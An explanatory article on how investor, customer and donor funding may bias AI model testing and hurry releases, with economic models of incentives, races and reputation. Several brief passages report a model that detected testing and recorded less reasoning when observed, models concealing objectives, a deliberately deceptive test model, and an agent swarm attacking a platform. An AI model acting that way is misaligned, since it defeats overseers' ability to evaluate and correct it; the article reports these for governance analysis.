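# How funding and procurement incentives shape evaluation and deployment decisions in AI development

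## Who pays for AI development, who tests the models and who decides on release

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the most capable AI models. They test each new model for capabilities and dangers before releasing it, and outside organisations also test some models. Investors, cloud companies, customers, foundations and governments pay for this work. Funding incentives are the gains and losses that these payers attach, on purpose or not, to what a developer or tester does. For example, a strong model may attract new investment, and a tester who embarrasses a client may lose the next contract. Procurement incentives arise in the same way when a large buyer, often a government, sets conditions for its purchases. People disagree about whether these incentives change what is tested, what is published and when models are released. Medicine has an older version of this dispute,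 and researchers there call the tendency of studies to favour whoever paid for them funding bias or sponsorship bias.

### From investment to release

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a useful example because it had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Investors help pay for a new Claude model before it exists by buying shares. Cloud companies, including Amazon and Google, supply computing capacity under compute commitments, which are contracts that oblige an AI company to buy a set amount of capacity over several years. Such contracts, like investment agreements, may contain a trigger clause, which transfers money or rights when a named event or milestone occurs. Customers' fees for existing models also help finance the next one. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, as Financial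 Express reported in *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), and around 250 of them brought in at least $10 million. Employees also have a financial stake because part of their pay is equity, meaning shares or share-like rights in the employer, which they usually earn over several years (vesting).

The developer then trains the model and runs capability evaluations, which test what the model can do, including dangerous things. For example, a tester might have the model try to break into a computer network built for the test and count how often it succeeds. Developers run many of these evaluations themselves and bring in third-party evaluators for some. Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test a developer's models or check its practices. The developer compares the results with its safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. At the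 safety review, the developer decides whether the test results and the safeguards allow a release. When it releases the model, it also publishes a system card, a report that describes the test results and the safeguards.

Executives and the board above them usually have the final say on release. Anthropic has tried to keep investors at some distance from its board. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the outcome, generally elects a majority of the directors. The co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, and strategic business partners hold most of a class of non-voting shares. Outside shareholders therefore cannot force a release by voting. But the directors must still weigh shareholders' financial interests alongside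 the company's public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic also needs customers and capital regardless of who holds the votes.

Test results also influence the customers and funders who pay for AI development. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) maps six kinds of actor: developers, evaluators, customers, regulators, funders and the media. Customers cannot directly check a model's capabilities, so they rely on published scores. Funders also consider the scores, along with sales, press coverage and past incidents. Capital then goes to developers with high scores, which makes high scores more valuable and gives developers more reason to train for the test.

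### Who pays the outside testers

Two of the best-known third-party evaluators take opposite positions on who should pay them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, is funded mainly by donations and has taken no money from AI companies. Its first large funding came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR announced in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) that it would spend the money on ways to test whether AI systems can act as autonomous agents. It also receives government money from the UK's AI Security Institute, a donor that tests models itself, and through a small contract with the European AI Office.

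Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. It argues that evaluation should grow into an industry like other established ones, and that evaluators should earn fair pay. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations Apollo evaluates. It also bars staff from evaluating organisations in which they have a financial interest.

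METR refuses fees but has other ties to developers. They give it access to their models and a significant quantity of free tokens, the units in which they measure use. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, listed this free access among the organisation's conflicting incentives, along with donations from individual employees of AI companies. METR accepted those donations within limits at the time but now declines them. Free access matters because an evaluator needs the developer's permission to test, which the developer can withdraw (access dependence). Apollo Research has the same dependence, in addition to the fee it receives.

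Anthropic and OpenAI handle thousands of times more money than nonprofit evaluators such as METR. Anthropic took in $17 billion and spent $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and it has committed to about $895.4 billion of spending, most of it on computing and infrastructure. OpenAI's revenue in the same quarter was about $10 billion. Its operating loss was $10.9 billion according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), and $13.5 billion according to the Financial Times, as cited in Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (2026). The lower figure matches the adjusted margin that OpenAI reportedly gave investors, so it probably leaves out some costs. METR's annual operating budget was around $8.2 million in 2025, according to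 *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, an entry in Impala's database of nonprofits. Anthropic took in about that much every 64 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. METR's cash budget probably understates its resources because it also receives free tokens, but those come from the companies whose models it tests. The *Funders* page of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that runs benchmarks and tracks the industry, lists a $22.7 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

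### What counts as bias

Here, a finding or decision is biased if it would have been different with the same evidence and a neutral payer, meaning one who gains equally from every answer. Hardly any real payer is neutral. A developer would like its model to pass, a donor who fears an AI catastrophe may be readier to fund a worrying result, and a government may want its own country's industry to win. The neutral payer is therefore only a standard for comparison. A report that overstates a danger because a donor hoped for a worrying result is as biased as one that understates it because a client hoped for a reassuring one.

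A conflict of interest exists when someone who must judge fairly would also gain from a particular answer. It does not prove that the judgement was wrong. If a developer pays an evaluator to find out whether a model can write working malware, the evaluator has a conflict of interest from the day it signs the contract, even if every line of its report is correct. If the model writes the malware and the evaluator knowingly reports that it cannot, the evaluator has committed fraud. If a fault in the test software crashes the model's program and the evaluator mistakes the crash for a failure by the model, it has made an honest error, provided that it would have made the same mistake whoever paid.

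A report can be biased even if nobody lies. For example, an evaluator might check its software for faults whenever the model does alarmingly well, but not when the model fails. Each check is sound and everyone involved may be sincere, but the evaluator corrects errors in only one direction, so its report is more reassuring than it would have been under a neutral payer. A payer effect is a systematic difference of this kind, across many findings or decisions, that comes from who pays. It can be easier to establish than bias in a single report, because chance errors tend to cancel out over many reports.

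### Four points at which bias can enter

Bias can enter at the choice of question, the conduct of the test, the reporting and the decision.

Payers often have a say in what researchers measure at all. In March 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres. Every figure in the tracker may be right, and the grant may still have drawn effort away from something that a neutral payer would have thought more urgent. No check on accuracy would reveal a bias of this kind. (At this point "the same evidence" in the definition has to mean the same world to investigate, since the payer helps to determine which evidence comes into being.)

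The results of a test depend heavily on how many attempts the tester allows, which tools the model may use, and whether the tester can try a version without the safeguards that make it refuse. After its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and on Claude, METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had lacked the access for a proper evaluation, and that nobody should consider it to have audited either model. A test under such limits is more likely to miss an ability than to report one the model lacks, so restricted access tends to make the results more reassuring.

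Selective reporting means publishing favourable results and leaving out the rest. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for a pilot study. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) disclosed the terms. Each company could redact its own non-public information, and could leave the pilot without public notice until it had approved any of that information for the report. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and withdrew. METR also said it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly because its work relies on good relations with the companies. It stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the published text, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. METR takes no fees from these companies, so any pressure it felt came from its reliance on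 them for access.

Two companies with identical test results could make different release decisions because one needs revenue sooner. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026. Reuters reported in *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) that OpenAI expected to burn that amount over the year. Its quarterly performance was also running nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The companies' finances have made no difference if both would release the same model at the same time on the same evidence.

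Anthropic is under pressure too. It warned investors that new models could develop too quickly to leave time for evaluation and safeguards, CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If that happened, someone would have to choose between delaying a release and going ahead before the tests were finished. After the share sale, which raised $81.3 billion, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary and not to bend "to either business or political pressure", according to *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* in Hindustan Times. Critics can hold him to that promise, but if Anthropic releases a model with tests missing, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether it rushed for financial reasons or soundly judged that those tests did not matter.

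### Why a payment and a finding prove little together

If a developer pays an evaluator who then reports that the model carries little risk, readers can't tell from the payment alone whether it influenced the finding. The model may really carry little risk, in which case an evaluator paid by a neutral party would have reported the same thing.

Even across many reports, a difference in results between developer-paid and donor-funded evaluators does not establish bias, because the two groups may evaluate different kinds of models. Suppose there are 100 models. Developers hire evaluators for 50 models they feel confident about, and 45 of these are low-risk. Donor-funded evaluators choose the 50 that worry them, and 35 of these are low-risk. If every evaluation is correct, developer-paid evaluators report low risk in 90% of cases and donor-funded evaluators in 70%. The 20-point gap comes entirely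 from which models each group evaluated, though it could be mistaken for an effect of who paid.

The choice of models can also hide a real bias. If the two groups of evaluators swapped batches, the developer-paid evaluators would have the one with 35 low-risk models. If they then wrongly rated ten of the other 15 as low-risk, both groups would report low risk in 90% of cases, and the statistics would not show the bias.

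A useful comparison varies who pays the evaluator and keeps the model the same. Two evaluators with different payers could test the same model with the same access. A lottery could assign evaluators, so that developers no longer choose their own. Or researchers could follow one evaluator before and after a change in who pays it. Later events sometimes show that a report was wrong, as when a model in use does something the report had ruled out. But a year without incidents after a reassuring report may be due more to luck or safeguards than to the quality of the test.

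AI development offers few comparisons of this kind, because a handful of companies build the leading models and a handful of organisations test them from outside. METR and Apollo Research have different fee arrangements, but both need access from the developer, and they do not always investigate the same questions. Dave and colleagues used simulation partly because real experiments are scarce. Language models play strategy teams, investment committees and regulators, and the researchers can change one rule while keeping the rest fixed. They used the simulation to study whether benchmark designers should keep their questions private, and they present the results as hypotheses because their own assumptions partly determine the outcome. The simulation cannot replace evidence about who pays real evaluators.

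With so little direct evidence, people who follow AI development are divided among four positions. Some think money from investors and customers biases tests towards reassuring results and leads developers to rush releases. Others think the same money rewards careful testing, because an unsafe model can drive away a developer's customers, damage its reputation and lead to expensive lawsuits. A third group distrusts grant-makers, because it believes foundations worried about catastrophe tend to fund researchers who find alarming things. A fourth group thinks the source of the money matters less than the terms of the funding: who picks the evaluator, whether the fee depends on the result and who controls publication.

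## The case that money biases testing and hurries release

People who think that money biases testing and hurries release can make their case without accusing anyone of lying. Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI safety, described the heads of the AI companies as well-meaning people "trapped in this race to the bottom", according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now also campaigns for AI safety, warned that the companies were "moving fast and breaking things" to gain market share. Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned from Anthropic, told Axios that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". But Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He was worried about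 what would happen as the pressure grew, so his words are better evidence of what an insider fears than of what Anthropic has done.

Academic critics make a similar argument about research. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compare large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's earlier funding of science. They believe industry funding warps academic work whatever the funder intends. They do not claim that technology companies set out to influence researchers, which they say they could not prove.

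The argument is that employers and investors reward what they can measure. They can measure releases and test scores, but nobody can count the accidents that careful testing prevented, so people shift their effort towards releases and scores. Anyone who does not shift loses ground to competitors who do. If all of this is true, test results will be more reassuring and releases earlier than they would be if a neutral party were paying, even if everyone involved wants a safe model.

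### What employers can and cannot measure

Investors can check a model's release date and benchmark scores, but careful testing is much harder to reward. If a tester spends an extra month on a model and finds nothing, the employer cannot tell whether the model was safe or the tester missed something. If the tester finds a fault and engineers repair it, nobody sees the accident that might have followed.

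One objection is that developers can measure much of their safety work, for example by counting the evaluations they completed, the attacks their safeguards blocked and the faults they repaired. Building contracts offer some support. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom noticed that commercial construction contracts often reward timely completion, while home remodelling contracts rarely do. They think this is because commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, so a builder cannot earn the bonus with shoddy work. A developer that could check the quality of its testing just as well could safely reward speed too.

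The reply is that such counts measure how much testing took place, and good results may still mean little. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, a podcast episode critical of the companies, describes tests of OpenAI's Astra model. Around half the time, the model could tell it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning after learning that someone was reading it. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The testers reported the unwelcome result, so the case is not evidence that they were biased, but it suggests that some dangers are much easier to measure than others. Testers can see whether a model broke into a practice network, but they have no comparable way to see how it behaves when it believes nobody is watching.

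### How a bonus moves effort

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom analyzed what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. Their leading example is the dispute over paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, but opponents thought teachers would drop whatever the tests did not cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

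In the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, t₁ and t₂, at a personal cost C(t₁ + t₂) that depends only on the total. The employer cannot see the effort, only a noisy measure of performance, x, and pays a wage of αx + β, where β is a fixed salary and α is the bonus per unit of measured performance. Because extra effort has the same personal cost on either task, the worker will do some of each only if a little more effort on either would raise pay by the same amount. If the employer cannot measure the second task, it pays no bonus for it, and any bonus on the first leads the worker to put all their effort there. An employer who needs both tasks may therefore do best to pay no bonus at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a contractor whose work is worthless if the contractor entirely neglects the part the customer cannot measure.

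In this model, people on a fixed salary still work because they enjoy working up to a point. Within that limit, they don't mind how they divide their effort, so they follow the employer's wishes. A bonus for one task gives them a reason to favor that task.

A numerical example shows how this could happen at an AI company. Suppose an engineer has 40 hours to divide between testing a new model and preparing its release. (In the full model she also chooses her total hours.) The company pays her a bonus if the model comes out on schedule, and each hour she spends on the release raises the chance of that by one percentage point. She also cares about safety, so the first hour of testing is worth $195 to her. Each further hour is worth $5 less than the one before, because the early tests catch the most.

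With a bonus of $5,000, an hour of release work is worth $50 to her. The 30th hour of testing is also worth $50 and the 31st only $45, so she tests for 30 hours and spends ten on the release. If the company doubles the bonus to $10,000, an hour of release work is worth $100. The 20th hour of testing is worth $100 and the 21st $95, so she stops testing after 20 hours. She does a third less testing, although she values each hour of it as much as before. The company may also value safety as much as before, and may have raised the bonus because a customer offered more for an early release.

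The company could restore the 30 hours by paying her an extra $50 for each hour of testing. But it can count hours more easily than it can judge care, so it would also pay for slow or superficial tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend dividing the work instead, so that one worker has strong incentives for tasks that are easy to measure and another has weak incentives for tasks that are hard to measure. An AI company could do this with a separate testing team that earns no release bonus. The bonus would no longer reduce testing hours, though it could still influence whoever decides on release.

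### Staff who care about the mission

Many people at AI companies say they care far more about safety than about money. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival, Hindustan Times reported. But the engineer in the example also cares about safety, and the larger bonus still changes how she spends her week. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for work that people do without extra pay. Whether the bonus changes her testing depends on how strongly she cares. If every hour of testing were worth $1,000 to her, she would test for all 40 hours under either bonus. The larger bonus would therefore not reduce testing by people who feel as strongly as Thomas says he does, as long as they decide how long to test.

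A sense of mission can also be a reason to hurry. Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about Google DeepMind and its co-founder Demis Hassabis, told Mounk in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence* that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each began by aiming to be safer. Coxon wrote in his resignation post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed at length in Turkish, that people at Anthropic understand the risks well but compete anyway because they believe that nobody else will act responsibly and conclude that they must get there first.

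This answer to the objection weakens the argument that money hurries release. A company that hurries because it distrusts its rivals would also hurry if a neutral party were paying, so its haste would not be due to who pays. Mallaby thinks the founders share a general human willingness to accept the risks of new technology, and he does not blame pay either.

### How careless methods can spread without intent

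The tobacco industry influenced science by choosing which projects to fund. The Council for Tobacco Research, which it set up, paid for a good deal of sound work. But the people who selected the projects, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged that nicotine was addictive or smoking dangerous. They welcomed research into other possible causes of lung cancer, including keeping birds as pets. Abdalla and Abdalla think technology companies could influence AI ethics in a similar way without planning to, because researchers who need grants will adapt their proposals to the funder's outlook.

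Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the funding of computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received money directly from large technology companies. Among those who had published on AI ethics, the share was 19 of 33 (58%). It was also 58% among faculty working on AI of any kind, so ethics researchers were no more likely than their AI colleagues to have such funding. The funding of another 118 people was unknown, so the share of the whole group is certain only to be at least 29%. Most importantly, Abdalla and Abdalla established that conflicts of interest were common at four elite universities, but they did not compare what funded and unfunded researchers found, so whether the funding affected findings remains open.

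*The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) uses a simulation to show how rewards could lower standards in a field where everyone is honest. In the simulation, 100 laboratories test hypotheses, 10% of which are true. Each laboratory starts with an 80% chance of detecting a true effect (its power) and a 5% chance of getting a positive result for a false hypothesis (a false positive). Its effort, or rigour, starts at 75 on a scale from 1 to 100. More effort reduces false positives but slows the laboratory down. Laboratories can always publish positive results on new hypotheses but never negative ones.

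After each round, the program picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks ten at random again and copies the one with the most accumulated credit, which comes mainly from publications. The new laboratory uses the same methods, with occasional small random changes. No laboratory cheats or adjusts its methods to earn more credit. Smaldino and McElreath ran the simulation for a million rounds, 50 times for each setting. When they held power fixed and let effort vary, effort fell and false positives multiplied.

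Their formulas show roughly how much careless laboratories gain. At the start, 1,000 new hypotheses produce 80 correct positive results and 45 false ones, so 36% are false. At the lowest possible effort, the same number of hypotheses produce 80 correct positive results and 600 false ones, so 88% are false. The careless laboratory also works faster, so in total it publishes almost nine times as much.

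In Smaldino and McElreath's model, having laboratories check each other's results did not solve the problem, although a failed replication took 100 times as much from the original laboratory's score as a new publication added. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its minimum, only more slowly. In a simpler version without inheritance, enough replication made careful laboratories score higher on average, but some careless ones escaped detection by luck, and the highest scorers were among them. Careless methods therefore spread if the top scorers start most of the new laboratories.

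Smaldino and McElreath also collected reviews of real studies in the social and behavioural sciences. The studies' average power to detect a small effect was only 24%, and it did not improve between 1960 and 2011 despite repeated calls for larger studies. Smaldino and McElreath call the empirical evidence persuasive but not conclusive.

Third-party evaluators could be subject to similar selection. If developers preferred evaluators who worked quickly and raised few problems, those evaluators would win more contracts and train more staff, who would take their habits elsewhere. Few evaluators have been around long enough for selection to act over generations, but they could copy a successful competitor directly, which Smaldino and McElreath expect to speed up the process. Smaldino and McElreath also stress that researchers' careers rarely depend on the number of publications alone. If developers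 chose evaluators for their rigour, careful methods would spread instead.

### How rivals push one another to take risks

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e, which they call enmity, is how much a team minds losing to a safe rival.

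In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, where s is the safety level. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, where n is the number of teams, and lower safety makes those wins more dangerous. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), so teams choose that level, or full safety if the figure is above 1. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams choose 0.2, which gives an 80% chance.

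The race becomes more dangerous when teams know their rivals' capabilities. If all capabilities are public, the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead. A leader far ahead can take full precautions, while one with a rival close behind must cut its precautions until the rival no longer gains by cutting its own. With the same values of μ and e, the chance of disaster rises to 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Published benchmark scores may have some of this effect, since they show AI companies how close their rivals are.

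Extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With μ at 10 and e at 1, the chance of disaster is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. The chance falls because only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

The model doesn't include investors, but money could affect it through e, which represents how much a team loses if a rival succeeds safely. That loss is greater for an employee whose equity is worth much more if her own company wins.

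David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that the companies can slow down without anyone's approval if they want to, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 and remained one of the leading developers. Rodriguez calls that decision expensive and admirable, but points out that every week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers. A joint slowdown would avoid this problem, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that it would need a waiver from competition law so that the authorities did not treat it as collusion.

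Within a fortnight in June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both warned that AI was advancing too fast, released new flagship models and filed to go public (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*). Companies might act this way because they felt trapped or because they did not much want to slow down. A pause of a few weeks does not settle the question either, because it does not show what a company would lose by pausing for longer.

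### Whether the models assume their result

A sceptic can fairly say that all three models assume their conclusion. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team can move ahead by taking fewer precautions. Smaldino and McElreath assume that careful laboratories produce less. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that, under their cost function, higher pay for one task always draws attention away from others. Their more general formula also covers tasks that make each other easier. In that case, a bonus for the measured task becomes more attractive because it also encourages the other task.

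Smaldino and McElreath defend modelling because an argument that fails even in theory cannot be the right explanation. Some of the models' results are also hard to guess from their assumptions, such as the failure of replication to stop the decline, or the conditions under which more teams make a race safer. But none of the models show how large the effect is at a real AI company. There is better evidence from drug trials and aircraft certification of what happens when the party under review pays, though those industries differ from AI in many ways.

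Testing early in development can speed up a release, because it may reveal a fault that would take far longer to repair later. Shortly before a launch, when the date is fixed and staff and computing capacity are limited, another week of testing usually means either delaying the launch by a week or leaving out a test. The case that money biases testing is therefore most convincing for the last weeks before a release.

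## The case that money rewards careful testing

A developer that drops a test shortly before a launch gains a few weeks of sales. If the model then causes an accident, the developer may lose customers for years, and governments may restrict what it can sell. People who think money rewards careful testing believe the possible loss usually outweighs the early sales. If they are right, even a developer that cares only about profit should want to find faults before its customers do.

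This argument depends mostly on business customers. A company that builds Claude into its product has to answer to its own customers when Claude makes a mistake, so it has good reason to pay extra for a reliable model. Anthropic tries to attract such companies by stressing its attention to safety, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

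A rich developer can also run tests that outsiders cannot. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described Anthropic researchers trying to build a deceptive version of Claude that would appear to aim for helpful answers while secretly trying to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The researchers wanted to know whether standard training would remove the deception. An outside evaluator would need its own copy of the model and enough computing power to retrain it, and a nonprofit such as METR has far less money for this than Anthropic.

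### What Anthropic told investors about accidents

Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its share sale (the S-1), filed in October 2026, that harmful use of its models could lose it customers and revenue and expose it to legal claims, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* (2026). It also said that it might discover some of a model's abilities only after release, and then have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense. Losing even one large customer would hurt, because two of them bring in about a fifth of its revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026).

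A government can stop an AI company's sales faster than its customers can leave. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce imposed export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). An accident could prompt a similar order, whatever the reasons for that one.

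A prospectus is weak evidence of how a company makes decisions. Companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks, the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News. They also have a legal reason to do so. John Coffee, who teaches securities law at Columbia, told Hindustan Times that approved disclosures would limit Anthropic's liability for securities fraud if disaster struck.

Anthropic warned investors that a serious accident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. This warning also complicates the argument, because if it is right, careful rivals share the consequences of a careless developer's accidents. Each developer then has less reason to be careful than if customers and governments blamed only the company responsible, but more reason to want its rivals to be careful.

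Anthropic hopes to influence those rivals through what it calls a "race to the top", in which a developer that adopts strict safety practices and still does well commercially puts pressure on others to copy it. Anthropic describes its safety framework as "a model for industry-wide safety standards". In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators the same access to its models as employees have, and Sam Altman soon posted that OpenAI would do the same.

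In that case, a rival did copy a commitment to testing, but doing so cost it little. Hindustan Times judged that none of the proposals Amodei made at the time would seriously hurt Anthropic's business. Some developers have made more expensive choices, such as withholding a model or pausing training. Competition can also push a developer to weaken its safety commitments. When Anthropic loosened a core safety pledge, Heidy Khlaaf accused it of dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*.

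### When a reputation is worth more than a shortcut

Economists have a standard model of how reputation can keep a seller honest. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) consider a seller whose only penalty for breaking a promise about quality is that customers stop buying. They conclude that the seller will keep quality up if the future profit it would lose exceeds the one-time gain from cutting corners.

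A dollar next year is worth less to the seller than a dollar today, so the seller discounts future profit. If it expects a profit of π every year from next year on and discounts at a yearly rate r, those profits are worth π/r today. If cutting corners would bring in a one-time gain of G, the seller keeps quality up when π/r is greater than G.

Suppose an AI developer makes a profit of $2 billion a year and would lose all of it if customers learned that it had skipped important tests. It discounts future profit at 10% a year, so that profit is worth $20 billion today. Skipping the tests would let it release a model early and gain $5 billion once, but this is less than the $20 billion it could lose, so it runs the tests.

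If the discount rate alone rises to 50%, perhaps because the developer urgently needs cash or expects a rival to take its market soon, the same $2 billion a year is worth only $4 billion today. The developer then skips the tests, although its customers would punish it just as severely as before.

The model also implies that customers who want reliable quality have to pay more than the product costs to make. If competition drove prices down to cost, the seller would earn no profit on future sales and would lose nothing when customers left. Klein and Leffler add that heavy spending on advertising can signal that a seller is trustworthy, because the seller would lose the value of that spending if its customers left. Anthropic's spending on its reputation for safety may work the same way, because the company could not sell that reputation after an accident.

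Anthropic has a great deal of future profit to protect, because nearly all of its share price is for profit it has yet to earn. *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (The Paypers, 2026) reported that its shares were worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of their first day of trading. *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (WGCU, 2026) put its adjusted operating income for the first half of 2026 at $1.6 billion. At that rate, investors were paying about 400 times a year's income.

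Suppose that skipping a month of testing raised the chance of an accident that destroyed the company by one percentage point. Shareholders would lose $13 billion on average, more than twice Anthropic's monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A board that cared only about the share price would therefore wait the month. This argument holds only if the board knows that the risk has risen and the accident would ruin the company, not just embarrass it.

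MacLeod surveyed research on contracts that courts cannot fully enforce and found that how well reputation protects quality depends heavily on what is being sold. In many situations, better law or payment for performance would do more than reputation.

### What customers can see

Customers cannot punish poor quality they never notice. If the developer in the example had only a one-in-five chance of being caught, its expected loss would fall from $20 billion to $4 billion, and skipping the tests would pay even at the original discount rate. Rogerson (1981) studied markets where buyers learn about quality only by using a product and sometimes still misjudge it.

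Customers of AI companies can judge everyday quality fairly well. A software firm will soon notice if a model keeps writing code that doesn't work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to customers' dislike of several of its Opus models, at a time when OpenAI's Astra was impressive. But a software firm has no practical way to check whether a model could help someone build a weapon. If serious accidents are rare, a careless developer may also go for years without one.

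The developer may not know how safe its model is either. Anthropic warned investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It said that its ability to measure alignment, meaning how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends, "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Klein and Leffler's seller knows when it is delivering poor quality, whereas an AI developer could run every test it has and still sell an unsafe model without knowing it.

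Some evidence suggests that business customers make AI companies more open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores thirteen companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored higher on average than those that mainly serve consumers or serve both. The gap was widest on how companies build their models, such as the data they use, where the business sellers earned around five times as many points. One explanation in the index is that a company building a model into its own product needs more information than an ordinary consumer and takes on some of the model's risks.

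The comparison covers few companies, and their scores vary widely. IBM scored 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66 and Amazon 39. These four average 68, or 59 without IBM. The difference may also have other causes. For example, a company that is not competing to build the most capable model may have fewer secrets to protect.

The index is also weak evidence about the leading developers. Companies count as hybrids if they offer both a consumer app on Google's app store and direct access to their main model for other companies' software. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this, so they fall outside the high-scoring group, even though businesses provide most of Anthropic's income. The index also measures disclosure rather than careful testing, and a company could test thoroughly but publish little, or publish a full account of poor tests.

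### When the harm falls on other people

Customers also have less reason to leave if an accident hurts someone else. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Paypers reported that OpenAI later told investors its growth had sped up after it launched Astra in September, and that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion. The attack did not drive away enough customers to stop OpenAI growing. OpenAI may still have lost some sales, because demand for a better model could have hidden the loss.

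In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the prospectus counts harm to the public only where it might become a cost to Anthropic. He keeps a register of people already harmed by AI's failures, including someone in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document on the risks to people other than investors.

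Lawsuits can make developers pay for harm to outsiders. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, has warned that Anthropic could face the "mother of all product-liability lawsuits". But the legal economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a company may take too little care when an accident could do more damage than it could pay for.

Suppose an accident would do $10 trillion of damage, and one more test would reduce its probability by a tenth of a percentage point. The test is worth $10 billion to society. Shareholders in a company worth $1.3 trillion cannot lose more than that, so the test is worth only $1.3 billion to them. If the test costs $3 billion, the company will skip it. The threat of lawsuits therefore gives a developer good reason to prevent moderate accidents but too little to prevent the largest.

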